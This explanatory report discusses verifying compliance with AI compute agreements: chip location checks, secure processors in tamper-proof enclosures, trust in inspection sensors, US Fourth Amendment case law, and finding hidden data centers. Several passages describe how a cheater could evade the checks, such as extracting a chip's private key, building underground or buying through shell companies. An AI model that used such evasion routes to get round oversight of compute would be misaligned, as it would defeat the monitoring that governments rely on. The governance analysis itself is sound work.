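A chip can help prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is nearby. Inspectors learn roughly where the chip is but nothing about what it computes. A cheater could defeat the check by extracting the chip's private key, the secret number that identifies it, and using another machine to answer from the approved location.

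Nvidia has developed a tracking tool that covers 100,000 GPUs and plans location checks for cloud companies outside the United States, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The company has given no start date, and the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The checks could show that a chip had left Texas for China, but not that it had moved to a warehouse across town.

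Chips could also report what they compute. Baker and colleagues think built-in features might eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. Some of these features are already common, such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. But the chips would have to resist tampering by their owners, and OVIG cites recent research showing that AI jobs running in protected hardware can still be attacked. Owners might have to replace older, insecure chips.

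Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative that could work with existing chips. A secure processor would sit beside each chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, but Baker and colleagues listed tamper-proof enclosures among the unsolved problems in 2025. A company might hesitate to put thousands of expensive chips in enclosures that could destroy them by mistake.

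### Who checks the equipment

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, notes that human-led audits require some access and trust. Technical checks still require trust in the equipment. A company may fear that a sensor secretly records more than it should, and inspectors may fear that the company has altered the sensor.

Checking the equipment can expose secrets too. To make sure a chip has no hidden function, experts might scan its layout and compare it with the design files, which are among the chipmaker's most valuable trade secrets. The chipmaker may have no other part in the inspection and little reason to share them. Even this comparison might not be enough. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary.

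Software creates a similar conflict. The company will want to read a sensor's program before allowing the sensor into its server hall, but a cheater who has the program can use it to practice evading detection. Inspectors could keep the program secret and analyze the readings elsewhere, but the raw readings would then leave the site and reveal when the company trains its models. Sending out only an alarm would reveal less but leave inspectors with less evidence to re-examine if they later suspected a mistake.

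Random selection can reduce distrust of simple devices. Suppose inspectors bring 20 identical sensors and the company picks 10 at random to take apart. If the inspectors had doctored five of the 20, the company would have less than a 2 percent chance of opening none of them. This works only if the company's experts would recognize the alteration, which is much easier with a current probe than with an AI chip.

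Each side can also rely on its own electronics. In Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, a passive optical splitter gives the company a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so it can confirm that they receive only hashes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies the same idea more widely, so that both sides need to trust only simple analog parts they can inspect. Repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring protect the rest of the system.

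*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets a realistic goal for these designs: inspectors should be very likely to catch any cheating large enough to matter, and the equipment should not weaken the site's own security. This standard is sensible for large training runs, which give inspectors many chances to notice cheating, but it would be too weak for an agreement that banned small experiments.

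### How a narrower check changes the legal position

Installing a sensor on private premises still requires consent or legal authority, but a judge is more likely to find a narrow check reasonable. A warrant could specify the device, the racks, the dates and which results may leave the building. Such a check intrudes much less than letting an inspector read training records.

A narrow check also weakens a takings claim, because the company's secrets keep their value if inspectors receive only a hash or an alarm.

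The government might go further and compare the sensor to a drug-sniffing dog, but the comparison does not fit Kimpson's detector. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a dog sniff during a lawful traffic stop was not a search, because it revealed only the presence of drugs that nobody has a right to possess. Kimpson's detector signals undeclared work, whether or not that work is banned. It was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, which could be legal. A check that reported only a breach of the treaty's limit would be closer to the dog sniff, but installing it would still involve a physical intrusion, which a sniff from outside a car avoids.

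An alarm could also help the government get a warrant for a fuller search. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Court held that a dog's alert can provide probable cause if the dog has performed reliably in controlled tests. A judge might treat a sensor the same way, which would make published error rates important evidence. One alarm from one chip would probably not be enough, but simultaneous alarms from thousands would be much stronger evidence, provided that an undeclared or oversized run was a crime. Kimpson suggests treating an alarm as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly, which they investigate first rather than taking it as proof of guilt.

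### Hidden clusters

Current sensors, network gateways, re-runs and training proofs work only at sites that inspectors know about. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared computing from their design. Location reports from chips could help inspectors detect unknown sites, since a chip that stopped reporting would attract attention, but older chips cannot send them.

To find hidden sites, governments would have to rely on evidence such as satellite images, customs records and whistleblowers, which Wasil and colleagues note don't require the suspected country's permission. A cheater could try to hide a site by building underground, releasing heat into a large body of water, placing the data center inside a power plant, buying through shell companies or keeping the staff small. Combining several of these methods would be expensive, and one mistake could expose the site.

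Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips. Counts at declared sites would then help show how many chips were unaccounted for. If chipmakers had delivered a million chips to American buyers and the register listed 980,000, inspectors would know 20,000 were missing, though not where they were. As monitoring at declared sites improves, cheaters will have more reason to build elsewhere, so governments should not pay for better sensors by cutting chip tracking or whistleblower protection.
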